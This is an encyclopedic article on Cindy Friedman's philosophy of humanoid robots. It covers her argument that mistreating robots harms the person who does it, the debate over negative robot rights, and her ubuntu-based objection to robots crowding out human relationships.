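# Cindy Friedman on moral relations between humans and humanoid robots

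## Cindy Friedman's work and the question behind it

Cindy Friedman is a philosopher who studies how relating to humanlike machines as if they were human affects the interaction and the person. She trained in South Africa, took her doctorate in the Netherlands in 2025, and has published since 2020 on the ethics of social robots, which engineers design to interact with people in interpersonal ways. Such a robot may hold a conversation, respond to touch or read a facial expression. Much of the philosophical writing about these machines is about whether they are tools, persons or something for which there is no word yet. Friedman takes part in that debate, but she is mainly interested in the people who interact with the robots. Someone who confides in a robot every evening, or who shouts at it, may be changing their own character and their other relationships, regardless of what, if anything,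 goes on inside the robot.

### From Pretoria to Utrecht

Her first long work on the subject was her MPhil dissertation at the University of Pretoria, *The Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Sexbots* (Friedman, 2020). Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem supervised it, and the Centre for AI Research, a South African research network, sponsored it. Friedman noted that many authors had described the moral and social effects sex robots might have, but few had proposed ways of dealing with them. She therefore asked what ethical conditions should govern how people interact with sex robots, so that the technology would stay mainly beneficial.

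The dissertation rests on a distinction between what people use sex robots for, meaning the roles the robots fill in society, and how people use them, meaning how they behave towards the robot. Friedman focuses her ethical assessment on how people use them, because she holds that a technology is good or bad only through its use. Suppose two people buy the same model for companionship, but one is gentle with it and the other rehearses cruelty on it. On Friedman's view, the moral difference lies in their conduct, and judging only the product would miss it.

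One obvious difficulty is that how people use a robot can't be fully separated from how it is designed. A manufacturer that programmes a robot to submit to anything has already encouraged some kinds of conduct over others. Friedman gives this more attention in her later work. By 2025 she was asking how people should decide whether to create and deploy humanlike robots at all, a question about the technology as well as its users.

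After her work on sex robots, Friedman (2020) extended her concern with the human side to social robots in general. In *Human-robot moral relations* (December 2020), she argued that a person who mistreats a robot may be morally harmed by doing so.

Meanwhile, Utrecht University had advertised a four-year doctoral post under the title "The Ethics of Humanoid Robots", which became the title of her thesis. ISPR's *Job* (2020), a repost of the vacancy by a society for research on presence, contains the original brief. It describes two trends that might converge. Engineers were building robots that look like people, and AI systems were taking over decisions that people used to make, such as advising doctors on whether to resuscitate coma patients. The brief's central question is whether people should reassess the ethical uniqueness they associate with being human if humans are no longer the only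 ones who look and act human. This question is primarily about the moral standing of humans, and the brief mentions Kant's ethics, in which humanity is an end in itself. An undated profile by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, describes her project in much the same terms.

The finished thesis, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (Friedman, 2025), has a different focus. It collects papers on three questions: how relating to humanoid robots as if they are human affects our interactions with them, how it affects us, and how the answers can help people weigh the benefits and risks so that they make responsible decisions about creating and deploying the robots. The thesis is 150 pages long and dated 21 March 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Supervised Work*. Its supervisors were Ingrid Robeyns, Sven Nyholm, Lily Frank and Lucie White. Friedman takes her account of what a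 humanoid robot is largely from Nyholm. The vacancy had also named Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, who is not among the final supervisors.

Friedman's most recent article, *Artefacts of Change* (Friedman, 2025), appeared in a journal on 28 March 2025, a week after the date on her thesis. It lists her affiliation as Utrecht's Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies.

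Her doctorate formed part of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a Dutch research programme that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. The partners are the universities of Twente, Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven, with Wageningen, Leiden and the University Medical Center Utrecht also taking part (Leiden University, 2019). The €27 million budget combines €17.9 million from Gravitation, a grant scheme that the Dutch education ministry finances and the Dutch Research Council supervises, with matching funds from the partners. Philip Brey of Twente was the main applicant, and the project was the first in philosophy to win a Gravitation grant, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* explains that the programme studies technologies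 that unsettle the concepts and values people use in moral thinking. Its members speak of conceptual disruption when a technology makes it uncertain when a concept, such as "person", applies. Friedman's project belonged to a research line called "The Human Condition" and concerned disruption of the concept "human being". She also wrote *Social Robots and Society* with Nyholm and other colleagues for the programme's introductory book of 2023. It discusses whether it makes sense to treat robots with moral consideration.

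### The basic concepts

Suppose a man kicks a humanoid robot in a hotel lobby. The robot staggers and cries out, and a child watching begs him to stop.

The man is a *moral agent*, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The robot is not a moral agent, or is one only in a very limited sense. If it had knocked the man over, people would have looked for someone to blame at the hotel or the manufacturer. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong or benefit, and whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A being can be a patient without being an agent. For example, kicking a newborn baby would wrong it, even though nobody holds the baby responsible for what it does.

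A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally in their own right, so asking whether the robot in the lobby has moral status is much the same as asking whether it is a moral patient. Some authors use the terms more loosely. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, treats agency and patiency as two dimensions of moral status, and defines patiency as the extent to which something is an object of moral concern. In that sense the robot has some patiency as soon as the child starts to worry about it. Friedman instead calls the robot a *perceived moral patient*, something that people experience as a moral patient whether or not it is one. The child's distress, though real, is therefore not evidence that the kick hurt the robot. In her 2020 paper Friedman treats robots as only perceived moral patients, and in her 2025 article she explains that this is because current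 robots cannot feel what it is like to be treated in a certain way.

On the *properties-based approach*, whether the man has wronged the robot depends on what the robot is like, and above all on whether it is conscious or can feel pain. If it cannot, he has damaged a machine but has not wronged it. Most people reason about stones and insects in much the same way, but the approach requires knowing whether a robot has these properties, which is notoriously hard to tell from the outside. Friedman complained in 2020 that disputes over robot consciousness slow down work on ethical problems that people already face, and she wanted a way round these disputes.

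On the *relational approach*, moral status depends on how beings relate and appear to one another. A defender of this view would consider the robot's place in people's lives before asking whether it has a mind. *Can we wrong a robot?* (2023) distinguishes relational theories that appeal to human responses from those that appeal to the value found in relationships. In the lobby case, the horror of a bystander who has never seen the robot before is a response. If the robot had been an old woman's companion for ten years, there would also be a relationship, and a theory might give weight to that relationship but none to the bystander's horror. A theory can also take both properties and relations into account, an option for which Friedman cites a text she wrote with Nyholm.

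One can object to the kick without granting the robot any moral status. The hotel can complain about damage to its property, as it could about a dented car. A more interesting objection, which philosophers of robotics call the *indirect argument*, is that people should treat a thing well because of what mistreating it does to people. A man who gets used to kicking something that looks and cries like a human being may become readier to hurt human beings. Anne Gerdes and Kate Darling have adapted this argument from Immanuel Kant's view of how people should treat animals. In this form, it depends on the psychological claim that conduct towards robots carries over to conduct towards people, which reflection on the concept of a robot cannot establish. Friedman reasons in a similar way about mistreatment and went on to defend negative rights for such robots in *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid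 Robots* (2022). These are rights not to be interfered with, such as the right to be free from violence.

The usual explanation for why kicking a robot would affect someone more than kicking a vending machine is *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that are not human. Friedman draws on Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who describe it as an evolutionary adaptation that helped early humans tell friends from enemies, recognise predators and form alliances with other groups. Designers of social robots deliberately exploit this tendency because people deal more easily with a machine they can treat as company. Anthropomorphism does not require a false belief. The man in the lobby knows he is kicking a machine, but he may still wince when it cries out. Friedman traces the robot's power to affect human relationships to this double awareness, in which people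 respond to it socially while knowing it is an artefact.

### Why robots that look human

Friedman uses a spectrum from Nyholm to explain why the robot in her example is humanlike rather than, say, a vacuum cleaner. Friedman (2022) used the same spectrum in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* to define "humanoid robot".

One end has robots that neither look nor function like people, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, self-driving cars and assembly-line machines. The middle has what Nyholm calls paradigmatic robots, such as SoftBank Robotics' Pepper. It has a face, arms and a torso, but its shiny white shell makes it clear that it is a machine. The far end has robots whose makers want them to be as realistically human as possible, perhaps even to pass for human one day. The best-known example is Hanson Robotics' Sophia. It has a mobile and very lifelike face,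 recognises people's expressions and answers in conversation, though the back of its head is transparent and shows the electronics. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's replica of himself also belongs in this group.

Friedman reserves "humanoid robot" for this last group. Her usage is narrower than the everyday one, in which a head, two arms and an upright body are often enough, and Pepper would count. A social robot doesn't have to be humanoid. Paro is shaped like a baby seal, and the chapter *Social Robots and Society* adds R2-D2 from *Star Wars* as a fictional example.

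Friedman concentrates on the most humanlike robots because people anthropomorphise robots more as the resemblance to humans grows. People do become attached to less humanlike robots like Paro. But when a robot both looks and behaves like a human, the brain tends to interpret its behaviour as if a human had produced it, a finding Friedman takes from Giulio Sandini and Alessandra Sciutti. People then experience a more realistic social relation with the robot. She also has a practical reason. In 2025 she still considered humanoid robots fairly rudimentary and far from being mistaken for people, and she thought this was a good time to examine them because a technology is much harder to correct once a society depends on it.

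This supports a difference of degree. In the abstract of her thesis, Friedman goes further and writes of ethical implications unique to humanoid robots, which is harder to defend. If attachment to a robot seal can also displace human company, or cruelty to a robot dog can coarsen the person who inflicts it, then humanoid robots worsen a general problem rather than create a new one. Her early paper was about social robots as a whole. She is best read as narrowing her focus to humanoid robots because the effects she worries about should be strongest there.

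### Main papers

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists most of the following.

- December 2020: *Human-robot moral relations*, in the proceedings of a South African conference on AI research.
- 2022: *Emotional Embodiment in Humanoid Sex and Love Robots*, with Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank, in the collection *Social Robotics and the Good Life*.
- June 2022: *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, in the journal *AI and Ethics*.
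- 2023: *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots*, in the proceedings of the Robophilosophy 2022 conference.
- 2023: *Social Robots and Society*, with Nyholm and eight other authors, in the research programme's introductory book.
- March 2025: *Artefacts of Change*, in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

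## Why mistreating a robot may harm the person who does it

In *Human-robot moral relations*, Friedman describes three ways in which a human who interacts with a social robot can be a moral patient.

One person can use a robot to do something to another. If a manager steers a telepresence robot to an employee's desk and uses it to humiliate her, he is the moral agent, she is the moral patient, and the robot's role is roughly that of a telephone. A robot can also affect a human directly, as when a care robot drops the man it is lifting out of bed. He is the patient, though it is harder to say who the agent is. Friedman concentrates on a relation she presents as new to the debate, in which a human is the patient of what he or she does to the robot, as the man in the hotel lobby would be of his own kick.

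In steps, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People perceive social robots as conscious, whether or not the robots are.
2. Someone who perceives a robot as conscious also perceives it as something one can treat well or badly, so the robot is a perceived moral patient.
3. Treating a perceived moral patient immorally may morally harm the person who does it.
4. If an action morally harms someone, that person is a moral patient of the action.
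5. So a person who mistreats a social robot may be both the moral agent of the mistreatment and an actual moral patient of it, while the robot is only a perceived one.

Friedman bases her conclusion on perceived consciousness (step 1) and the possibility of moral harm (step 3). The argument also needs steps 2 and 4 to connect them.

Perceived consciousness matters because a man who kicks something that seems to feel the kick is overriding whatever normally holds him back from hurting people. The argument needs only the appearance of consciousness, so philosophers can accept it whether or not they think robots could be conscious. Friedman also states that robots are *no more than* perceived moral patients, which does take a side, at least about present robots. But her conclusion about the human doesn't depend on that statement. If the robot did turn out to feel pain, the kick would harm both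 the robot and the man.

It is less clear what moral harm means. It might mean that the man's character deteriorates, making him more willing to be cruel again. Or it might mean that acting cruelly is bad for him in itself, whatever happens afterwards. Friedman later wrote of damage to people's "moral fibre", which suggests the first reading. On that reading, step 3 is a psychological prediction.

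### The Kantian ancestry

Kant held that only rationally autonomous beings are ends in themselves. Animals can feel but are not rationally autonomous, so in his view people owe them nothing directly. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant thought the man damages the humanity in himself, though he does not wrong the dog. The man may also come to treat people badly, since anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

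In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery lists nearly twenty authors who have defended a version of this reasoning for robots, including Friedman, Gerdes and Nyholm. Darling is the best known. Flattery's version has two premises. The first is that people who regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like sentient beings (those that can feel pleasure and pain) become more likely to treat humans badly. The second is that people ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly. It follows that people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

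In this version the victims are other people, whereas in Friedman's 2020 argument the person who mistreats the robot is harmed. Suppose a hermit tortures his robot every day and never meets anyone again. Friedman's premises give him a reason to stop if the torture is making him crueller, but Flattery's don't. Her argument is weaker as a basis for law, though, because many people think adults should be free to ruin their own characters.

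### From one person's character to society's

In her paper on negative rights, Friedman extends the argument to society. Because humanoid robots are humanlike, people relate to them in a humanlike way. If people treat robots immorally within these relations, they may damage their own moral fibre and, collectively, that of society. Friedman argues that people should grant humanoid robots at least some negative rights, such as freedom from violence and discrimination, because preventing mistreatment would protect society from moral degradation.

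The claim that harm to individuals becomes harm to society needs an explanation. The harm might add up if enough people mistreat robots. It might also spread by example, as the writer David Levy suggested. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, quotes Levy's worry that children who watch their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to think it acceptable to treat people the same way. Sweeney answers that children also see their parents hit a crashed laptop, and nobody expects them to conclude that they may treat people like that. Levy's worry therefore applies only if children put robots in the same category as people, which is more likely for a robot with a human face than for a laptop.

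Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, gives an example that shows how freedom from discrimination can make sense even for a machine. A man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Many people would call this racist, and an argument like Friedman's could explain why it should worry a society even if neither robot minds.

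### Rights for robots or duties for people

Friedman's argument probably doesn't give robots a *right*, though. Violating a right normally wrongs whoever holds it, but on her argument people should leave robots alone because violence towards them is bad for humans. A law against defacing war memorials similarly puts a duty on everyone without giving the memorials rights. The argument also protects robots only where mistreating them would harm humans. If a technician calmly dismantles a worn-out humanoid in a closed workshop, nobody's character is likely to suffer, so the argument gives her no reason to stop. Friedman's wording leaves room for protecting robots for their own sakes as well, but her human-centred argument gives no reason to do so.

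Several philosophers have made this complaint about indirect arguments in general. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, thinks moral consideration should be based at least partly on the thing that receives it. David Gunkel objects that Darling's proposal turns robots into instruments for human benefit. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots have no moral status, so critics who complain that it gives robots no moral claim are rejecting that assumption rather than finding a fault in its reasoning. That seems right, but it settles little about the word "rights", which Flattery uses for any protection that a society gives through law or custom, even the custom of addressing someone as "Doctor". Friedman's robots can certainly have rights in that thin sense.

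These protections would still differ from property law, because they would forbid people to abuse robots they own, as animal cruelty laws do for pets. People can support this without appealing to rights. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Anco Peeters and William McDonald deny that robots can have rights but argue that people must grant them another kind of moral consideration, because relationships with robots are opportunities to develop virtues and vices.

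Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that the vocabulary has practical consequences. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Given the harm machines do to the most marginalised people, they want ethicists to discuss limits on machines instead. They think the closest legal precedent is corporate rights, which in their view have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters, and they fear that robot rights would shield the AI and robotics industries from accountability.

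The legal worry applies to Friedman, though their charge that robot rights rest on fantasies about sentient machines does not, because her argument doesn't require robots to be sentient. A robot can't go to court, so somebody would have to invoke its rights for it, most obviously the company that owns it. A security firm could then sue a teenager who shoved its humanoid guard, on the ground that he had violated the guard's freedom from violence. Friedman could avoid this by asking instead for a duty not to abuse humanoid robots, which public authorities would enforce. Her argument supports only such a duty, which would protect society's moral fibre as well as rights would.

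### Whether cruelty carries over

A duty of this kind still needs evidence that mistreating robots makes people worse. Sweeney doubts that it does. People believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but they explicitly believe that a robot feels no pain. She proposes that people see a social robot as a mechanical object overlaid with a fictional character that they largely create themselves. Someone may leave a cinema in tears but laugh about it minutes later, and she expects distress over a damaged robot to fade in the same way.

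Flattery replies that people's moral reactions are not very sensitive to these beliefs. In the best known of Darling's workshops, groups played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes. Darling then told them to punish the robots, which made the participants uncomfortable, and finally to destroy them. Everyone refused, though they all knew the robots could not feel. Many viewers were similarly upset in 2015, when Boston Dynamics published a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot. Flattery worries that people who regularly suppress such reactions will weaken them, and that the same reactions restrain people from hurting humans.

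This evidence shows that people have these reactions, but not that overriding them when dealing with robots weakens them towards humans. Surgeons, for example, learn to cut into bodies without flinching, but do not usually become indifferent to stabbings. In 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly, and relied on comparisons with other kinds of violence.

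Mistreating a robot can be compared to playing violent video games. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that playing them is associated with more aggression and less empathy, though other research finds no such link, and nobody has established that they cause real-world violence. Flattery prefers the comparison with cruelty to animals, because animals, like robots, have bodies. People who abuse animals are also more likely to abuse humans. Sweeney objects that a general tendency to aggression could explain both kinds of abuse, without one causing the other. Flattery accepts this for some people, but thinks that abusing animals could still entrench the tendency.

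Sweeney also cites a more relevant study, in which Hiniker and colleagues (2021) found that conversational techniques children had practised with artificial agents did not appear to carry over into their conversations with people. This counts only mildly against Friedman, because the study looked at how children talk rather than at cruelty in adults. But it is a reason not to assume that habits formed with machines readily carry over to humans.

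Step 3 of Friedman's argument is therefore a plausible conjecture, but the evidence supports about as much as her "may", which is a weak basis for legislation. Flattery notes that heavy drinking and stressful jobs, such as policing, probably also make people more likely to treat others badly, and hardly anyone would ban them for that reason. One reply is that a law could cover only the most lifelike robots, but lawmakers would still have to judge how much risk justifies a ban.

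### Cruelty as a vice

Sparrow relies on virtue ethics, which evaluates actions by the character they express, so that his argument does not depend on the prediction. He is inclined to think that fantasy shapes behaviour, but he considers the dispute so entrenched that an argument relying on this claim will persuade only those who already agree. Suppose a man beats a realistic robot dog while it cowers and cries, and finally destroys it with a baseball bat. Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would enjoy this, so it is vicious even if the man never harms anything alive.

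Sparrow does not think the same holds for kindness. He thinks someone who pats a robot dog and takes it for walks every day does nothing admirable. He gives two reasons. First, people judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, but they judge a hopeless attempt to help someone to be much less admirable than actual help. Second, virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness, whereas cruelty needs no wisdom. Sparrow makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal or person.

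Friedman can't simply replace her own account with this one. If the beating only reveals cruelty the man already had, it gives others a reason to criticise him but doesn't harm him. For him to be the patient of his own action, the beating must make him a worse person or be bad for him in itself.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, is more helpful to her because he considers habits. He argues that deliberate cruelty also requires knowledge, since a person has to know how to do harm and that it is wrong. And even if kindness to a robot isn't real kindness, someone might practise it on the robot now to be kind to people later. On this view the person who acts can also be the patient of a good action, and robots could improve people as well as corrupt them. Coeckelbergh doubts that practising a virtue can be so neatly separated from exercising it. His proposal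 also brings back the assumption that Sparrow wanted to avoid, because the practice is useful only if it carries over to how someone treats people.

Sparrow had found at conferences that many people shared his intuitions, but he had not tested them. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) first tested them in an experiment, reported in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each of 146 adults in the United States read four short stories about a person's treatment of a robot, all from one of ten levels ranging from the least to the most morally permissible behaviour. Participants rated the person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance on ten-point scales, and then how permissible the behaviour was. The virtue ratings averaged about 3 at the lowest level and about 8 at the highest, roughly the same distance from the midpoint of 5.5. Wang and colleagues concluded that participants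 praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

Their formal test is less convincing than these averages. It relates the virtue ratings to the permissibility ratings, but the three permissibility questions hardly measured the same thing. Their reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Wang and colleagues count the best-fitting curve, a cubic, as symmetrical, but every cubic curve is symmetrical about its own point of inflection, which need not lie at the neutral point of the scale. Sparrow could add that he was defending a view about how people *should* judge. The experiment does weaken his appeal to shared intuitions. It doesn't affect Friedman's step 3, because it measured what observers think of a person who mistreats a robot, not what happens to that person.

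### Whether to build humanlike robots at all

Even if cruelty to robots does carry over to people, protecting robots may not be the best response. Flattery points out that people create the risk themselves when they build robots that seem sentient, and then propose to control it by giving those robots rights. Building fewer of them would be safer and less socially contentious. He concludes that supporters of the indirect argument should accept that, other things being equal, designers should minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people interact with. Showing users that the robot is a machine, as the visible electronics in Sophia's head do, would not be enough, since people react to lifelike behaviour even when they know it comes from a machine.

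The principle allows exceptions, such as when a lifelike robot provides health care that would otherwise not be feasible. Friedman has little reason to reject it, since she later became interested in whether people should create humanoid robots at all. But the principle makes her negative rights a second-best measure, for robots that people have good reason to build or have already built.

Kamil Mamak (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs*, agrees with Friedman that the human shape matters. He argues that the law should treat two robots with the same features differently if only one looks human, because mistreating a humanoid could harm humans indirectly and sometimes directly. He and Friedman may disagree about where the protection should apply. In an earlier article, which Flattery cites, Mamak focused on the discomfort that public violence against robots causes,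 and he opposed banning such violence in private. Friedman's 2020 argument applies at least as strongly in private, because mistreating a robot may harm the person who does it even when no one is watching.

Both of them depend on the human shape making a large difference. In the abstract of her thesis, Friedman writes that people relate to humanoid robots as if they were human "far more so than with any other type of robotic technology". *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (Banks, 2025) provides a partial test. Banks reanalysed 1,395 stories in which 465 people had described how humans might treat a humanlike, animal-like or machinelike social robot morally or immorally. She checked the stories for 36 forms of perceived moral patiency and found that their frequency was largely the same across the three shapes.

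Banks found two exceptions. People were most likely to write about giving up resources to the robot when it was animal-like, though she suspects they wanted to keep their distance from that robot, which was shaped like a spider. They were most likely to write about designing robots to be free when the one they were considering was humanlike.

The result challenges Friedman's argument but does not refute it. Banks asked people for imagined stories about moral treatment and counted which moral themes appeared in them. Someone might think of the same ways to wrong a robot spider and a humanoid, yet find it much harder to hit the humanoid. Banks notes evidence that empathy varies with a robot's shape. In one experiment by Riek and colleagues (2009), which Flattery cites, people who watched videos of robots being mistreated felt more empathy for humanlike robots than for others. The human shape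 may therefore have more effect on how strongly people feel than on whether they see a robot as something they can wrong. In that case, humanoids would at most deserve stronger protection than other lifelike robots.

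## Why robots should not replace human relationships

In the 2019 documentary *Hi, AI*, a Texan named Chuck tries to start a romance with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot. He drinks his morning coffee with it, talks to it by a campfire and takes it on a road trip. In her 2022 paper on replacing human relations, Friedman argues that such a relationship can be morally concerning because the robot has taken the place of a human partner. This concern is separate from her argument about mistreatment, and it applies even when the person treats the robot well, as Chuck does.

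Friedman calls the danger *crowding out*. She is concerned about individuals who regularly spend time with a robot and, as a result, see much less of other people, rather than about a world overrun with humanoids, which she considers a remote possibility. She draws on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that people have limited time and attention for social relationships. For example, when Chuck spends an evening with Harmony, he isn't spending it with other people.

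Before Friedman, Robert and Linda Sparrow, and Amanda and Noel Sharkey, feared that care robots would leave old people with less of the human contact that lowers stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. Piercosma Bisconti suspected that people used to an always available sex robot would come to expect the same availability from human partners. Friedman draws on ubuntu to add an objection about moral development.

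### Becoming fully human

Ubuntu, a Zulu word with no exact English equivalent, refers to an ethical tradition of the Bantu-speaking peoples of sub-Saharan Africa. The saying most often associated with it is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", which Friedman translates more loosely as "I am because we are".

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke distinguishes three uses of the idea of ubuntu. Some people mean a worldview that they ascribe to precolonial African societies, others a political language that came out of the liberation struggles in Zimbabwe and South Africa, and others a philosophical concept. Friedman uses the philosophical concept, specifically ubuntu as an ideal of good character. On this ideal, a person can be more or less human. A cruel man is biologically human, but he isn't *fully human* because he lacks traits such as generosity, compassion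 and hospitality. Friedman compares this to the Yiddish compliment of calling someone a real *Mensch*.

People develop these traits only with one another, in what the philosopher Mogobe Ramose calls *humane relations*, in which each recognises the other's humanness. Gädeke characterises such relations by human equality, reciprocity and solidarity, but doesn't define the three separately. Friedman chooses them partly because they are easy to apply to robots. Her choice affects the result, because gentleness is also on the lists of ubuntu traits, and it would be harder to show that Chuck cannot practise gentleness on Harmony.

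Becoming fully human is also a duty. Friedman quotes Augustine Shutte, who calls it people's deepest moral obligation and says it means "entering more and more deeply into community with others".

Friedman says she will neither defend nor criticise ubuntu, only start from it, so her conclusion is conditional on it. The paper contains no argument against the view that a hermit can be as good a person as anybody else.

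### The argument, applied to Chuck and Harmony

Friedman's reasoning runs as follows:

1. People become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
2. People cannot have humane relations with humanoid robots.
3. So nobody can become more fully human through relations with robots alone.
4. If robots crowd out a person's human relations, that person has fewer opportunities to become fully human, which is a moral obligation.
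5. So it is morally concerning when robots crowd out human relations.

Most of the work goes into step 2, which she defends by going through Gädeke's three characteristics.

Friedman argues that Chuck and Harmony are not equals because Harmony is not a member of the human species and lacks the capacities that philosophers have thought make people equally human. These capacities, which she takes from Jeremy Waldron, are personal autonomy, reasoning, moral thought and action, and love. Harmony is also a product that people designed for their own use and can buy and sell. Even if Chuck never treats Harmony as a servant, they do not have equal standing.

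Chuck's relationship with Harmony isn't reciprocal. Harmony can answer him and behave as if it loved him, but on Friedman's view this is simulation, so Chuck cares for something that doesn't care for him.

According to Thaddeus Metz, solidarity requires people to invest emotions in one another. Chuck may well feel solidarity with Harmony, since he relates to it as human, but Harmony has no emotions to invest in him. Friedman also doubts that something non-human could understand what it is like to be human well enough to identify with him as a human.

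Reciprocity and solidarity therefore fail for nearly the same reason, that the robot feels nothing. Equality is a separate matter. Friedman's explanation of step 1 also contains a shortcut, the claim that one can experience genuinely *human* equality, reciprocity and solidarity only with another human being. If that is true by definition, it excludes robots whatever their capacities, and there is no need to discuss those capacities. The argument is more interesting if it leaves open whether a non-human could take part in a humane relation.

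### Robots as a means to human company

Friedman herself raises the objection that robots can help people relate to one another. The robot Kaspar is designed to help autistic children become more open to interacting with people. If it works, it gives them more chances of humane relations as they grow up. She quotes Prescott and Robillard (2020), who argue in *Are friends electric?* that social robots can help people acquire social skills and act as catalysts for human relationships. They also report that robots in a community for older adults started conversations between residents and drew them into the shared space. Neil McArthur similarly thinks sex robots might help victims of sexual abuse regain confidence in intimacy.

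Friedman accepts that this may be possible, but replies that the child becomes more fully human through the later relations with people. The robot only prepares the child for those relations, and it can do that only if it doesn't replace the people. Kaspar's own developers worry that it might, because a child who finds the robot more comfortable could become less willing to talk to anyone else.

The reply works, but it narrows her conclusion considerably. She now objects only to robots that replace human relationships, and whether a robot does that depends on what relationships the person would otherwise have had. If a housebound widow has no visitors, a robot companion does not replace any human company, unless her children would have visited had she not had the robot. By the standards of ubuntu, something would still be wrong with her life, but the fault would lie mainly with the people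 who stay away.

In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher says he thinks people often avoid old people because caring for them is uncomfortable. He suggests that if a robot took over some of the care, the old person would depend less on visitors and could meet them on more equal terms. The robot would then improve one of the relations Friedman wants to protect.

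### Danaher's case for equality

Danaher also challenges step 2 directly. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots can plausibly be friends even in Aristotle's most demanding sense, in which friendship is based on shared values and mutual goodwill rather than on usefulness or pleasure. In the IEET essay, he lists four conditions that philosophers commonly set for this kind of friendship: the friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals, and interact in varied circumstances.

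Danaher argues in two ways that a robot could meet the conditions for friendship. First, future robots may have minds. Second, nobody has access to a friend's inner life, so people judge friendships by how the friend consistently behaves. If a robot behaved equally well, Danaher thinks, holding it to a higher standard would be arbitrary.

Friedman reports that Danaher understands equality as having similar powers or capacities, which robots might one day have. She answers that current robots lack them, and quotes his admission that for now "we are their masters and they are our creations". She also cites Nyholm, who thinks friendship requires equal moral standing rather than equal ability.

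Nyholm's standard suits Friedman better than Danaher's. Prescott and Robillard point out that many valuable relationships, such as those with people who need care or with companion animals, are very unequal. A daughter and her father with dementia do not have similar powers, but their relationship can clearly still be humane. They do have equal moral standing. But if equality means equal standing, Friedman needs to show that Harmony lacks it, and she would rather not have to settle whether robots have moral status.

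Danaher's argument from behaviour is weaker than it looks, because friendship could consist of more than behaviour even if behaviour is the only evidence of it. If Chuck learned that a human friend had acted out every kindness from a script and felt nothing, he would probably conclude that he had been wrong about the friendship. Hornsby (2025) keeps this distinction in *Can humans be friends with social robots?* She argues that existing robots fail two necessary conditions for friendship, mutual love and mutual recognition, but that humans can have "quasi-friendships" with them, which may be of significant value to some people. She also thinks quasi-friendships have no place in an ideal human life, which brings her close to Friedman.

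### What better AI changes

Friedman restricts her argument to the robots of 2022. AI systems have since improved greatly at reasoning, planning and conversation, so parts of step 2 may no longer hold.

Friedman's claim that robots are not rational is the most open to challenge. She bases it on an account on which rationality requires self-consciousness. In a footnote she acknowledges that the matter is contested and that she has relied on writers who deny robots these capacities because this lets her formulate her argument. One of those she sets aside, Tshilidzi Marwala, holds that machines can be more rational than people. Anyone who judges rationality by the quality of reasoning now has much more reason to agree with him. Her claim about autonomy is open to a similar challenge. She says robots can perform some tasks on their own but cannot think independently or reflect critically on their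 own decisions. Today's systems can at least produce criticism of their own work and revise it, though this does not show that they do so from an outlook on life, as her definition requires.

Friedman's claims about love and care are much less vulnerable to advances in language models. With a present-day model, Harmony could answer Chuck far more aptly, but we would expect apt answers from a good simulation of concern as well as from real concern. The same applies to part of Friedman's argument about moral agency, since the account she uses requires consciousness and the ability to feel pain or fear death.

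Two further grounds do not depend on AI's abilities. A robot won't belong to the human species, however clever it becomes. And people own robots because the law allows it, which legislators could change without any technical progress. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that AI cannot reciprocate because it lacks attitudes such as care, and that if it acquired them, it would be a slave to humans, which is hardly compatible with good friendship. If Harmony could love Chuck, their relationship would meet Friedman's requirement of reciprocity but become much more unequal.

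So progress in AI does fairly little to weaken step 2, because the step depends mostly on feeling, species and ownership. Species is the weakest of these grounds. If a robot really could love, reason and suffer, and nobody owned it, it is hard to see why a relation with it would fail to develop someone's character merely because the robot was not biologically human. Friedman calls this debate important and leaves it for another occasion.

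### Ubuntu in defence of a robot

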